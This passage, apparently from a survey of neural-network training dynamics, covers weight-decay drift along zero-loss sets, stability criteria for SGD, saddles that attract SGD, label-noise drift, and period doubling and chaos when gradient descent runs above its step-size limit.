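Muşat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, uses the linear model from the opening with the loss (w₁ + w₂ − 2)² + λ(w₁² + w₂²), which omits the factor 1/2 from the squared error. The sum s = w₁ + w₂ and the difference d = w₂ − w₁ evolve separately. Each step of gradient descent multiplies d by 1 − 2ηλ and multiplies the distance of s from its final value, 4/(2 + λ), by 1 − η(4 + 2λ). With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, these multipliers are 0.998 and 0.598. A run that starts at (−1, 1) gets close to the line at about (0, 2) within about ten steps, then moves slowly along it towards (1,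 1), halving the remaining distance about every 350 steps. Muşat used three values of λ between 0.01 and 0.2. In each case the training loss became very low within about ten steps, while the error on new sums x₁ + x₂, which the model gets right only at (1, 1), took a few hundred steps to fall. Runs with smaller λ stayed closer to the line and took longer.

Muşat proves two results for general networks, both about gradient flow with squared error and very small λ. The first is that a run starting on the zero-loss set stays within any chosen distance of it forever if λ is small enough. Gradient flow never increases the total f + λ‖w‖², which equals λ‖w₀‖² at the start, so the norm of the weights never exceeds its initial value and f never exceeds λ‖w₀‖². When λ is small, only points close to the set have a loss that small within that bounded region.

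The second result is that the gradient of f close to the set is almost perpendicular to it, with an error proportional to the distance from the set. The loss therefore keeps the run near the set but hardly moves it along the set. Weight decay causes the motion along the set, with a velocity of about −2λ times the component of w tangent to the set. The run drifts in the direction that reduces the norm of w fastest without leaving the set, and it can stop only where w is perpendicular to the set. The drift takes on the order of 1/(ηλ) steps.

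For the two weights in series with f = (uv − 1)²/2, gradient flow with weight decay makes u² − v² decay exactly as e^(−4λt), and a run that starts near the positive branch ends at u = v = √(1 − 2λ). With λ = 0.001 and steps of 0.1, u² − v² takes about 1,700 steps to halve, while the error uv − 1 shrinks to its small final value within a few dozen. Weight decay replaces the continuum of possible end points with a single attracting point for each branch. On the zero-loss curve the squared norm u² + v² is also the sharpness, so weight decay leads to the flattest solution here, but not in general. For the linear model the sharpness is the same all along the line, so weight decay lowers the norm without reaching a flatter solution.

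How small λ has to be depends on the problem. In the two-weight example, the end point √(1 − 2λ) reaches zero when λ = 1/2, and for any larger value the weights converge to the origin, far from the zero-loss set.

Muşat also assumes that runs never meet a singular point, where J loses rank, citing Sard's theorem to show that such points have zero volume. But Sard's theorem is about target values, not weights. If the activation function is zero for all negative inputs, every unit in a layer can be off throughout a whole region of weight space, and J lacks full rank there. With analytic activation functions, singular points do have zero volume as long as J has full rank for at least one setting of the weights.

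The drift can affect what a network learns. Muşat derived a formula for how the first layer of a two-layer network should move along the zero-loss set, and used it to simulate training on addition modulo a fixed number. The training loss was exactly zero throughout, but the network began to answer unseen sums correctly only after about 1,000 steps, a delay known as grokking. At every step, the simulation set the second layer to its best value for the current first layer, so it shows that drift along the set is enough to produce the delay. Ordinary training moves both layers at once, which might add other causes.

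## How does mini-batch sampling change what attracts?

SGD applies a randomly chosen map at each step. With a mini-batch of one, it draws a training example i and applies φᵢ(w) = w − η∇fᵢ(w), where fᵢ is the loss on that example. With a mini-batch of B examples, it uses the average of their gradients.

All these maps leave every point of the zero-loss set unchanged. The loss on an example can't be negative, so at a point that fits every example, each fᵢ is at its minimum and has zero gradient. Close to the set the gradients are small, and so is the sampling noise, which is the difference between the mini-batch gradient and the full one. SGD can therefore come to rest when the network can fit the data exactly. It couldn't in the earlier example with losses (w − 1)²/2 and (w + 1)²/2, because the minimum of the average loss wasn't a minimum for either example.

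### The growth rate of a random product

Suppose that fᵢ = rᵢ²/2, where rᵢ is the network's error on example i, and let gᵢ be the gradient of the network's output on that example. At a zero-loss point, the Hessian of fᵢ is Hᵢ = gᵢgᵢᵀ. If the weights are a small displacement δ away from the point, a step on example i changes the displacement to

(I − ηHᵢ)δ

plus terms of second order in δ. A displacement tangent to the zero-loss set is perpendicular to every gᵢ, so it doesn't change. Every other displacement has a component in the normal space, which the vectors g₁, …, g_N span. Over n steps, SGD multiplies that component by a product of n randomly chosen matrices. Chemnitz and Engel define an exponent λ for the point as the long-run growth rate of this product:

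λ = lim (1/n) ln ‖Aₙ ⋯ A₂A₁‖

Here A_k is the matrix I − ηHᵢ for the example drawn at step k, restricted to the normal space. The limit λ is the same for almost every sequence of draws, by Kingman's subadditive ergodic theorem. With full batches, every factor is I − ηH, and λ is negative exactly when the sharpness is below 2/η.

The exponent depends only on the step size η and the tangent kernel K, whose entries are K_ij = gᵢ·gⱼ. To first order, a step on example i multiplies that example's error rᵢ by 1 − ηK_ii and subtracts ηK_ji·rᵢ from the error on every other example j.

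Suppose, for instance, that the gradients gᵢ are all perpendicular to one another and have the same squared length s. Each step of SGD then multiplies one error by 1 − ηs and leaves the others unchanged, so the errors shrink only if s is below 2/η. The full Hessian is the average of the N matrices Hᵢ, so its nonzero eigenvalues are all s/N, and gradient descent is stable if s is below 2N/η. With a thousand examples, the largest stable curvature s is therefore a thousand times smaller for SGD than for gradient descent.

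Chemnitz and Engel prove that, under some conditions, a zero-loss point is in the support of the distribution of SGD's limits if λ < 0 and isn't if λ > 0. They keep the three hypotheses of their theorem for gradient descent, but require the map for each example to be non-singular, not just the full-batch map.

The point must also be regular, meaning that it meets two conditions. First, no gᵢ has a squared length of exactly 1/η, at which a single step reduces the example's error to zero, or exactly 2/η, at which the error flips sign without shrinking. Second, the examples cannot be split into two groups such that every gradient in one is perpendicular to every gradient in the other, because the two groups' errors would then evolve separately. The perpendicular example above fails the second condition. Almost every collection of gradients meets both.

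The proof for λ > 0 uses moments of the random product. The argument for gradient descent, which confines the exceptional starts to a surface of zero volume, doesn't work here because the draws keep changing which starts are exceptional. In the simplest case, SGD multiplies a single weight w by a random factor m at each step. If the average of ln|m| is positive, the average of |m|⁻ᵖ is below 1 for small enough p > 0. Then |w|⁻ᵖ falls on average at each step, and a positive quantity that does this almost surely stays bounded. Since |w|⁻ᵖ would go to infinity if w went to zero, w almost surely doesn't go to zero.

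The theorem covers only batches of one example and networks with a single output, though Chemnitz and Engel expect that extending it to larger batches requires only a new definition of regularity. It also describes behavior in the limit of infinitely many steps, while a real run stops after finitely many. Even at a point with λ > 0, the growth rate over the first n steps can be negative with small probability, so a run that stops early may end near a point it would eventually have left.

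### Averaging the squared displacement

An older criterion, which Wu, Ma and E introduced in 2018, asks whether the squared displacement stays bounded on average over all possible draws. Ma and Ying extended it to higher moments in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* (2021). For a single weight with curvature hᵢ on example i, each step multiplies the mean square by the average of (1 − ηhᵢ)², which equals

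(1 − ηh̄)² + η²V

where h̄ is the mean of the curvatures and V their variance. This factor is at most 1 when η is at most 2h̄/(h̄² + V). The variance can only lower the limit, so it never exceeds gradient descent's 2/h̄.

With many weights, stability depends on the whole matrix of second moments, E[δδᵀ]. Each step changes this matrix linearly, so stability depends on whether the linear map has an eigenvalue above 1. Only some matrices are possible second-moment matrices, so Ma and Ying's condition was a constrained optimization problem. Mulayoff and Michaeli (2023), in *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD*, removed the constraint by proving that the top eigenvector always corresponds to a possible second-moment matrix. The largest stable step size is then 2 divided by the top eigenvalue of a certain matrix, as it is for gradient descent. For a network with D weights, the new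 matrix has D² rows, which makes it too large to compute for large networks.

The batch size affects this formula only through p = (N − B)/(B(N − 1)), which is about 1/B when the dataset is large. The threshold is the same as for a procedure that takes a step on a single example with probability p and a full-batch step otherwise, so shrinking the batch can never make a minimum more stable. Mulayoff and Michaeli also conclude that SGD with even moderate batches has nearly the same threshold as gradient descent. To test this, they trained small ReLU networks on a subset of the MNIST handwritten digits, with starting weights large enough to push the runs to the edge of stability. For batches of 32 or more, the final sharpness was almost exactly 2/η.

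That conclusion depends on the examples having similar Hessians, as the paper's bound on the required batch size shows. If the gradients are perpendicular, SGD with batch size B is stable when s is below 2B/η, so its largest stable step reaches half that of gradient descent only once a batch contains half the dataset.

Wu and Su (2023), in *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proved a simpler necessary condition: for batches of one, mean-square stability requires the trace of the Hessian, the sum of all its eigenvalues, to be at most 2/η. Gradient descent limits only the largest eigenvalue. The bound also follows from one of Mulayoff and Michaeli's inequalities, which for batches of one requires

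η ≤ 2 tr H / (average of ‖Hᵢ‖²)

where ‖Hᵢ‖² is the sum of the squared entries of Hᵢ. Since Hᵢ = gᵢgᵢᵀ, this is (tr Hᵢ)². The average of a square is at least the square of the average, which here is (tr H)², so η is at most 2/tr H. In the perpendicular case the trace is s, and the bound is exact. Ma and Ying's earlier bound on the trace was looser by a factor equal to the number of weights. Dexter, Ocejo and colleagues (2024), in *A Precise Characterization of SGD Stability Using Loss Surface Geometry*, replace the per-example Hessians with a single measure of their coherence, which gives a simpler sufficient condition for instability and also covers cross-entropy loss.

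### One weight with two curvatures

The exponent and the mean square can disagree, even in a model with one weight w and two equally likely examples with losses h₁w²/2 and h₂w²/2. Each step multiplies w by 1 − ηh₁ or 1 − ηh₂. By the law of large numbers, the growth rate of ln|w| is the average of ln|1 − ηh₁| and ln|1 − ηh₂| for almost every run, so the exponent λ is that average. With η = 1:

| Curvatures | Gradient descent multiplies w by | Exponent λ of SGD | Mean-square factor of SGD |
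|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 2.4 | −0.45 | −0.18 | 1.105 |
| 0.1 and 3.5 | −0.8 | 0.41 | 3.53 |
| 0.9 and 3.5 | −1.2 | −0.69 | 3.13 |

In the first row, each SGD step multiplies w by 0.5 or −1.4. After 100 steps, w has shrunk by a factor of about 50 million in a typical run, but its mean square over all possible runs has grown about 22,000-fold. About one run in 5,000 ends further from the minimum than it started, because it drew the steep example at least 68 times. The mean square comes almost entirely from runs that drew it about 89 times, which have a probability of around 10⁻¹⁶ and so would not appear in a simulation.

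In the second row, gradient descent is stable but SGD is unstable under both criteria. In a typical SGD run, |w| grows by half at each step, since √(0.9 × 2.5) = 1.5. In the third row, gradient descent diverges, but almost every SGD run converges, because the flatter example nearly cancels w whenever it is sampled.

This toy model illustrates the criteria, but Chemnitz and Engel's theorem doesn't cover it, because two examples can't have linearly independent gradients when there is only one weight. The theorem isn't needed here because the updates are exactly linear.

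The thresholds fall at different step sizes. For curvatures 0.5 and 2.4, SGD loses mean-square stability at η ≈ 0.97 and gradient descent becomes unstable at 1.38, but the exponent stays negative up to 2.42. For curvatures 0.1 and 3.5, the exponent is negative below 0.59 and again between about 9.7 and 10.3, where a step on the example with curvature 0.1 lands almost exactly on the minimum. Mulayoff and Michaeli mention such disconnected ranges as a peculiarity of criteria based on probability. Mean-square stability always holds on a single interval.

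When the curvature varies only slightly between batches, the mean-square threshold is always lower than the threshold set by the exponent. Expanding the two criteria around ηh̄ = 2 shows that the mean-square factor reaches 1 when ηh̄ is about η²V/2 below 2, and that the exponent reaches zero about the same distance above it. Schmid and Murray (2026), in *Stochastic learning flow*, note this symmetry and leave open where between the two thresholds SGD settles. The evidence so far favours the lower part of the range. Mulayoff and Michaeli object that the probabilistic criterion would let SGD converge well beyond gradient descent's threshold, which other groups didn't observe in two extensive sets of experiments.

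One explanation is that the loss of a real network isn't quadratic. If λ is negative but the mean-square factor is above 1, SGD can converge to the point, but a streak of steep draws can also carry a run out of the region where the linear approximation holds and produce a spike in the loss. Mulayoff and Michaeli point out that the run may then settle somewhere flatter. Chemnitz and Engel's theorem is consistent with this because it guarantees only a positive probability that SGD ends near the point.

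### Saddles that attract SGD

The same exponent can be negative at points that aren't minima. Gradient descent from a random start almost never converges to a saddle point whose Hessian has a negative eigenvalue. Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* that SGD can, if the sampling noise vanishes at the saddle. They call such points Type-II saddles, and symmetries of the network create many of them. At a Type-I saddle, the noise doesn't vanish and immediately pushes the weights away.

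The simplest case is again two weights in series, w and then u, applied to an input x. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so both gradients are zero on every example when both weights are zero. Near that point, the loss on an example with target y is approximately a constant minus xy·uw. A step on that example then multiplies the sum u + w by 1 + ηxy and the difference u − w by 1 − ηxy.

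Suppose there are two equally likely examples with xy = 1 and xy = −1/2. The average of xy is 1/4, so gradient descent multiplies the sum by 1 + η/4 at each step and always leaves the saddle. SGD multiplies the sum by 1 + η or 1 − η/2, so the sum shrinks in the long run when

|(1 + η)(1 − η/2)| < 1

which holds for η between 1 and about 2.56. The corresponding condition for the difference holds for η below about 1.56. Between 1 and 1.56 both shrink, and the saddle attracts SGD. Below 1, the sum grows and the network learns the correct sign for uw. Between 1.56 and 2.56, the difference grows instead, and the product uw takes the wrong sign. Above 2.56, both grow.

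According to an approximation by Ziyin and colleagues for small steps, a saddle with mean curvature h̄ < 0 along one direction attracts when the step size η exceeds −2h̄ divided by the average of h². In the example, this threshold is 0.8, compared with the exact value of 1.

The mean-square criterion can't detect this kind of attraction, because the factor (1 − ηh̄)² + η²V is above 1 for every step size when the mean curvature is negative. Ziyin and colleagues prove a general version: the set of starting points from which training converges on average to a saddle has zero volume.

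To test which criterion predicts real runs, Ziyin and colleagues trained a network with one hidden unit on 100 points. Its loss had a sharp minimum (curvature about 7.7), a flatter one (about 3.0), and a saddle at the origin. According to the mean-square criterion, a run at the sharp minimum should move to the flatter one when the step size increases. It moved to the saddle instead, as the exponent predicted. They also trained an 11-million-weight image classifier with some labels randomly changed, and large layers became sparse when both the step size and the noise were high. This fits the theory, but a run of 100,000 steps can't distinguish a saddle that attracts from one that SGD leaves very slowly.

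### Data that no weights fit

If no setting of the weights fits every example, a minimum of the average loss is usually not a fixed point of the individual batches' update maps, and the run ends up in a stationary distribution, which is an invariant measure of the random process. For the losses (w − 1)²/2 and (w + 1)²/2, the variance of this distribution is η/(2 − η), or 1/3 for η = 1/2 and 0.053 for η = 0.1. Mulayoff and Michaeli derive the general formula for a quadratic approximation of the loss, and use its overall factor of η to explain why the training loss drops when the step size is cut. The limit on the step size is the same as at minima that fit every example. In directions where the loss is flat, however, nothing pulls the weights back, so if the individual gradients have components there, the weights follow a random walk and their variance grows without limit.

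These results describe the distribution around one minimum. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024), in *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?*, worked out how SGD divides its time among several minima, using the theory of large deviations, which estimates the probabilities of rare events. With small steps, the run mostly follows gradient flow and only rarely goes uphill. If the noise is Gaussian with variance σ² in every direction, a path γ(t) has a cost

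∫ ‖γ′(t) + ∇f(γ(t))‖² / (2σ²) dt

and a probability of roughly e^(−cost/η). The cost is zero along gradient flow. Each connected set of critical points then has an energy E, defined as the lowest total cost of a collection of moves that leads there from all the other critical sets. The long-run probability of being near the set is proportional to e^(−E/η).

If the noise is Gaussian and equally strong everywhere, the energy is 2f/σ², up to a constant. If σ² = 1 and two minima differ in loss by 0.01, SGD spends about seven times as long near the lower one when η = 0.01, and about 500 million times as long when η = 0.001.

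When the strength of the noise varies with the weights, SGD may spend most of its time near a minimum that isn't the lowest. Suppose a single weight has one minimum with loss 0 and another with loss 0.1, separated by a barrier that peaks at loss 1.1, and that the noise variance σ² is 2 on the lower minimum's side and 1 on the other. The time to escape a minimum grows as e^(B/η), where η is the learning rate and B is 2/σ² times the height of the climb. B is 1.1 for the lower minimum and 2 for the higher one, so the run spends roughly e^(0.9/η) times as long near the higher minimum as near the lower one.

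In real networks the noise weakens as the loss falls. Azizian and colleagues show that if the variance of the noise is proportional to the loss, the difficulty of leaving a minimum depends on the logarithm of the ratio of the loss at the barrier to the loss at the minimum, and flatter minima are harder to leave. As the loss at the minimum goes to zero, this difficulty goes to infinity.

The theorem assumes that the noise has positive variance in every direction at every point. Sampling noise can't satisfy this in a network with at least as many weights as examples, since the gradients of N examples vary around their mean in at most N − 1 directions. The assumption also explains the apparent conflict with the work on saddles. Azizian and colleagues prove that SGD visits any saddle exponentially less often than some minimum, but their result relies on noise that always pushes the run off a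 saddle, and sampling noise doesn't do this at a Type-II saddle.

The time required is a bigger obstacle in practice. With η = 0.01, leaving the lower minimum in the example above would take on the order of e^110 attempts, or more than 10⁴⁷. A run can therefore reach its stationary distribution around one minimum without ever coming close to dividing its time among the minima in the long-run proportions.

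### Heavy tails

If an example changes both the curvature and the position of the minimum, each step has the form

w_next = (1 − ηh)w + ηb

with random h and b. A theorem that Kesten proved in 1973 says that, if the exponent is negative and the multiplier can exceed 1 in size, the stationary distribution has (under mild conditions) a power-law tail. The probability that |w| exceeds a large number x falls off like x^(−α), where α > 0 is the number for which the average of |1 − ηh|^α equals 1.

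For curvatures 0.5 and 2.4 with η = 1, α is about 1.47. The stationary distribution therefore exists but has infinite variance, consistent with the mean-square factor of 1.105, which is above 1. Displacements ten times larger are only about thirty times rarer. If η is below 2/2.4 ≈ 0.83, both multipliers are smaller than 1 in size, so the weight stays bounded when b is bounded.

Schmid and Murray looked for such tails in small two-layer networks trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They trained many copies from the same starting weights and estimated the tail index of the losses across the copies over the first 50 steps. Their theory, which assumes the weights are nearly Gaussian, predicted the variance less accurately as the index fell. This suggests heavy tails at small batch sizes, but the index measures the early spread of the losses, not the stationary distribution of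 the weights.

### Does SGD go round in loops?

Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, argue that SGD in deep networks follows closed loops rather than jittering randomly about a minimum. They approximate SGD by a continuous-time random process with noise covariance D(w) and assume that it has a unique stationary distribution, proportional to e^(−βΦ), where Φ is a potential and β is inversely proportional to the step size. Part of the motion pushes the weights down the potential. The rest, a velocity field j, moves probability around without changing the stationary distribution. They assume that j has zero divergence, so it neither compresses nor expands volume, and conclude that the most likely trajectories are closed.

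This kind of circulation occurs, for example, on a quadratic loss in two weights with curvatures 1 and 2 when the noise in the two gradient components is positively correlated. The stationary distribution is a tilted bell shape, and the weights circulate around the minimum on average, though their random jitter is much larger than this average motion.

The inference from circulation to limit cycles is weaker. Because j has zero divergence, it preserves volume and can't by itself have a cycle that attracts nearby paths. An attracting cycle also requires a potential that is lowest along a closed curve. Chaudhari and Soatto construct an example with a stable limit cycle around a saddle point, but their general result doesn't show that networks have such potentials. The paths of j stay on contours of the stationary density. With two weights these paths close up, but with three or more they can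 continue along a contour surface forever without closing.

Chaudhari and Soatto also state that j is nonzero whenever the noise is stronger in some directions than in others. A quadratic loss whose noise covariance D equals its Hessian is a counterexample. Its stationary distribution is an isotropic Gaussian, Φ is ‖w‖²/2, and j is zero everywhere. This case matters because the noise covariance is often roughly proportional to the Hessian near the end of training.

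For evidence, they trained a small network for 100,000 epochs on MNIST images shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels and recorded the weights after each epoch. The changes in the weights had extra power at low frequencies, and the weights stayed correlated over very long gaps. The spectrum had no sharp peaks, which they attribute to the nonlinearity of j. A slow drift along nearly flat directions would also produce the low-frequency power and long correlations, so the measurements rule out simple jitter around a point but don't show that the motion is periodic.

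### Drift under label noise

On the zero-loss set, mini-batch noise vanishes and SGD stops. If a fresh random error is added to the label at every step, the noise persists and SGD moves slowly along the set.

In the two-weight network with loss (uv − 1)²/2, each step still multiplies u² − v² by 1 − η²r², where r is the error, but r no longer goes to zero. If the label is 1.1 or 0.9 at random, r² averages at least 0.01, so u² − v² keeps shrinking. From (1.544, 0.648), where gradient descent stopped in the earlier example, it halves in about 6,000 steps with η = 0.1 and about 26,000 with η = 0.05. The run ends up fluctuating around (1, 1), the flattest point on the curve uv = 1.

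Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, explain the effect for general networks. With label noise, the noise covariance on the zero-loss set is proportional to the Hessian. Steeper directions therefore have more noise but also a stronger pull back towards the set. These effects cancel, so the weights jitter by the same amount, about √η, in every direction perpendicular to the set. The jitter averages to zero, but it changes the average gradient because the loss is steeper on average where its curvature is larger. This pushes the weights along the set towards smaller values of the Hessian's trace. The push moves the weights by order η² per step, and nothing opposes it, so the movement becomes substantial after about 1/η² steps.

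An earlier proof by Blanc and colleagues covered only about η^(−1.6) steps, during which the total movement goes to zero with η. Li and colleagues extended the analysis to 1/η² steps by tracking the point that gradient flow would reach from the current weights, instead of the weights. This removes the fast motion and leaves only the drift. They assume that the minima form a smooth surface on which the Hessian has constant rank, and the result is exact only in the limit of small steps. Their formula allows any noise covariance, and it gives no drift for ordinary mini-batch noise, which is zero on the zero-loss set. *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization* (2024) proves, under its assumptions, that in the small-step limit the loss falls exponentially as the weights approach the set, before the drift begins.

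Drift along the zero-loss set may never reach an endpoint. *Learning the identity* (2026) trains two-layer linear residual networks (in which each layer adds its output to its input) with two units per layer, and gives the label noise variance λ in one direction and 2 − λ in the other. For positive λ, the smallest singular value (stretching factor) of the first layer and the largest singular value of the second settled near their predicted values of λ^(1/4) and λ^(−1/4), which are 0.1 and 10 when λ = 0.0001. Halving the step size brought the measurements closer to the predictions. When λ is zero, the quantity that the drift lowers has no minimum at any finite point of the zero-loss set. It approaches its lower limit only as the first layer collapses in one direction and the second layer grows without bound.

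## What replaces a minimum once the step size exceeds its stability limit?

When the curvature at a minimum exceeds 2/η, where η is the step size, gradient descent from a random start almost never settles there. On a parabola, the run diverges. If the curvature varies, an overshoot can land where the loss is flatter, and the overshoots can stop growing. A cycle, or something more complicated, then replaces the minimum as the attractor.

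The loss f(w) = (w² − 1)²/4 from the first section shows the whole sequence. Gradient descent on this loss has the update map φ(w) = w − ηw(w² − 1). The curvature of the loss, 3w² − 1, equals 2 at both minima, so they lose stability at η = 1. Hofmann studied this map at larger step sizes. Much of the mathematics is older, because φ is a rescaling of a cubic map that mathematicians had studied decades before anyone connected it with training.

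### A network with two equal weights

The map φ also describes how a small network trains when its two weights start out equal. The two weights in series from the earlier sections have loss (uv − 1)²/2, and gradient descent changes them to u − ηrv and v − ηru, where r = uv − 1 is the error. If both weights equal w, both updates give w − ηw(w² − 1), so the weights stay equal and follow φ. (The network's loss is then twice f, because moving both weights together changes it twice as fast as moving one.) The next section covers weights that start out unequal.

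The network's output is w², so the minima at w = 1 and w = −1 give the same function. If the target is t instead of 1, dividing the weights by √t gives the same map with ηt in place of η, so the step-size thresholds given below are smaller for larger targets.

The same map turns up in other models. Chen, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2023), in *From Stability to Chaos*, derived it from phase retrieval, where the task is to recover a vector from the squares of its projections, and from two-layer networks that square their hidden units and keep their output weights fixed. They track z = η(w² − 1), which one step changes to

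z(z² + (η − 2)z + 1 − 2η)

When the training inputs are perpendicular to one another, each example's error follows this map separately, with its own effective step size. The error on one example can then cycle forever while the network fits the others exactly.

### Below the limit

The loss is r²/4, where r = w² − 1, and one step multiplies r by

η²r² + (η² − 2η)r + 1 − 2η

Inside the basin this factor never exceeds 1, and its lowest possible value is −η − η²/4. The loss therefore falls at every step, from every start in the basin, exactly when η² + 4η − 4 ≤ 0, which means η is at most 2√2 − 2 ≈ 0.828, the threshold from the first section.

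Above it, the loss can rise on the way to a minimum. For example, with η = 0.9 and a start at 1.27, the loss goes from 0.094 to 0.114 and then to 0.007.

At exactly η = 1, the multiplier at the minimum is −1, so whether the run converges depends on the terms after the curvature in the expansion. With those terms, two steps change a small error r to about r − 4r³, so the run still converges, but very slowly. After n steps the loss is about 1/(16n), whereas at any smaller step size it shrinks exponentially.

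### The two-cycle

Above η = 1, a displacement from the minimum grows by a factor of 2η − 1 per step and changes sign each time. The run might therefore settle into an alternation between a point p below 1 and a point q above it. Such a cycle must satisfy

q = (1 + η)p − ηp³ and p = (1 + η)q − ηq³

Adding the equations and dividing by η(p + q) gives p² − pq + q² = 1. Subtracting them and dividing by η(q − p) gives p² + pq + q² = 1 + 2/η. Together these imply

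pq = 1/η and p² + q² = 1 + 1/η

so that (p + q)² = 1 + 3/η and (q − p)² = 1 − 1/η. The two points are therefore

½(√(1 + 3/η) ± √(1 − 1/η))

and they exist only when η is above 1. There is a mirror-image cycle around −1.

At η = 1.1, the formula gives p ≈ 0.815 and q ≈ 1.116. As a check, φ(0.8146) = 2.1 × 0.8146 − 1.1 × 0.5405 ≈ 1.116. The loss alternates between 0.028 at p and 0.015 at q. Its average over the cycle is (1 − 1/η²)/8, which is about 0.022 here.

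The gap between the two points is √(1 − 1/η), so it grows continuously from zero as the step size crosses the limit, like the square root of η − 1. The average loss grows roughly in proportion to η − 1 and is 0.00025 at a step size of 1.001.

The curvature is 0.99 at p and 2.74 at q, while 2/η is 1.82. Hofmann proves that the two points always lie on opposite sides of 2/η. A short way to see it is to multiply the two differences, using the formulas for pq and p² + q²:

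(f″(p) − 2/η)(f″(q) − 2/η) = −(2η + 7)(η − 1)/η²

The right-hand side is negative for every η above 1, so one difference is positive and the other negative.

The two curvatures average ½ + 3/(2η), which is close but not equal to 2/η, but the average curvature along the segment between the points is exactly 2/η. The step from p to q is −η times the gradient at p, and the step back is −η times the gradient at q. The gradient therefore changes by 2(q − p)/η across the segment, and dividing by q − p gives the average curvature. This argument doesn't use the formula for f, so it holds for every two-cycle of gradient descent on a smooth loss.

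A cycle attracts nearby runs if a full trip around it shrinks small displacements. Since φ′(w) = 1 + η − 3ηw², the product of the multipliers at p and q is

(1 + η)² − 3η(1 + η)(p² + q²) + 9η²p²q² = 9 − 2(1 + η)²

At η = 1.1 the multipliers at p and q are −0.09 and −2.01. A step from q roughly doubles a small displacement from the cycle, but a step from p cuts it to 9% of its size, so every two steps reduce it to 18%. The product of the multipliers is 1 at η = 1, 0 at η = 3/√2 − 1 ≈ 1.121, where convergence to the cycle is fastest, and −1 at η = √5 − 1 ≈ 1.236. The two-cycle therefore attracts nearby points for step sizes between 1 and √5 − 1.

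The errors at the two points of the cycle have opposite signs, so they partly cancel. At η = 1.1 the outputs w² are 0.663 and 1.246, and their average, 0.955, is much closer to the target of 1 than either. Chen and colleagues suggest averaging predictions along the run for this reason. In their simulations, averaging smoothed the test loss, but the lowest test error generally came without averaging, from step sizes roughly in the range where the loss occasionally rises but still converges.

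### Which minima give way to a stable cycle

The change at η = 1 is a flip bifurcation: the multiplier of a fixed point passes through −1 and a two-cycle branches off. Not every minimum produces a stable cycle in this way. If x is the displacement from a minimum and η is exactly 2/f″, one step of gradient descent changes x to

−x − bx² − cx³, with b = f‴/f″ and c = f⁗/(3f″)

plus higher-order terms, with all derivatives taken at the minimum. Applying the step twice cancels the squared terms and leaves x − 2(b² − c)x³. If b² is greater than c, which is the same as 3(f‴)² > f″f⁗, the cubic term pulls the run back. The minimum then still attracts at the threshold, and just above it the pull balances the growth at a small stable two-cycle.

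For the two-minimum loss, f″ = 2 and f‴ = f⁗ = 6, so the condition holds (108 > 12). A parabola fails it because b = c = 0. The loss w²/2 + w⁴/4, whose curvature increases on both sides of its minimum, also fails it. The stability limit for this loss is η = 2, and above that every run that starts away from 0 diverges. Even below the limit, any run that starts with w² > (2 − η)/η diverges, so the width of the basin shrinks to zero as η approaches 2.

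This condition is local and does not cover runs that start far away. *Physics-Inspired Optimizers beyond the Edge of Stability* (Itin, 2026) recounts a 2022 proof by Ma and colleagues that the two-cycle attracts almost every starting point if the loss is symmetric about the minimum and its curvature decreases away from it.

### Period doubling

At η ≈ 1.236 the two-cycle also goes through a flip. The point p is a fixed point of the map formed by two steps of gradient descent, and its multiplier passes through −1. Each point of the two-cycle splits into a pair, and a stable four-cycle appears. At η = 1.27, the weight cycles through 1.168, 0.628, 1.111 and 0.780. It still alternates between values above and below 1, but every second overshoot is larger. Farid independently ran the same loss and found a two-cycle at η = 1.05 and a four-cycle at η = 1.27.

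The four-cycle then gives way to an eight-cycle, and so on. Hofmann found the later thresholds numerically:

| Change | Step size η | Gap from the previous change |
|---|---|---|
| minimum to two-cycle | 1 | |
| 2 to 4 | 1.23607 | 0.23607 |
| 4 to 8 | 1.28803 | 0.05196 |
| 8 to 16 | 1.29923 | 0.01120 |
| 16 to 32 | 1.30163 | 0.00240 |
| 32 to 64 | 1.30214 | 0.00051 |

From the second gap on, each gap between doublings is about 4.6 to 4.7 times as wide as the next. The ratio tends to Feigenbaum's constant, 4.669…, which is the same for essentially every smooth map with a single hump. Because the gaps shrink geometrically, infinitely many doublings fit below a finite step size, about 1.3023. Long cycles are hard to find in practice because those of length 8 or more occupy a range only 0.014 wide just below that step size.

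### Chaotic bands and periodic windows

Beyond η = 1.3023, the weight can move irregularly without ever repeating. Up to about η = 1.361, its long-run values lie in separate bands above and below 1, and it alternates between the two sides. The motion looks like a two-cycle with added noise, although the update is deterministic. Above 1.361, the last two bands join, and the weight no longer has to change sides at every step.

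The range of the motion has a simple formula. The map φ has a maximum at

w_c = √((1 + η)/(3η))

and no run that stays near the right-hand minimum can end a step above φ(w_c) = (2/3)(1 + η)w_c. In the long run it also can't fall below φ(φ(w_c)). At η = 1.5 these limits are about 1.24 and 0.23. At the lower one the loss is 0.22, close to the height of the barrier between the minima, which is 0.25.

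Stable cycles reappear in some ranges of larger step sizes, called periodic windows. At η ≈ 1.453, a run settles into the three-cycle 1.227, 0.326, 0.750. Windows like this begin when a stable cycle and an unstable one appear together at the same place, not by period doubling. Each window has its own cascade of period doublings at its upper end.

Windows make it hard to tell from a simulation whether a given step size is chaotic, because a cycle with a very long period looks irregular in any shorter run. "Chaotic" can also mean something weaker than having a chaotic attractor. Chen and colleagues prove chaos in the sense of Li and Yorke for every step size from about 1.598 to 2. That definition requires cycles of every length and an uncountable set of starting points whose runs never settle, but the set may have zero volume. By Li and Yorke's theorem, the three-cycle at η ≈ 1.453 already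 implies chaos in this sense, yet nearly every bounded run there ends up on a three-cycle.

### At most two attracting cycles

A simulation from a few starting points could miss an attractor with a small basin. For this map a theorem that Singer proved in 1978 rules that out. It concerns the Schwarzian derivative

Sφ = φ‴/φ′ − (3/2)(φ″/φ′)²

which for this map equals −6η(1 + η + 6ηw²)/(φ′)². It is negative wherever φ′ isn't zero. Applying a map with a negative Schwarzian derivative several times gives another such map, because S(φ∘φ) = (Sφ∘φ)(φ′)² + Sφ.

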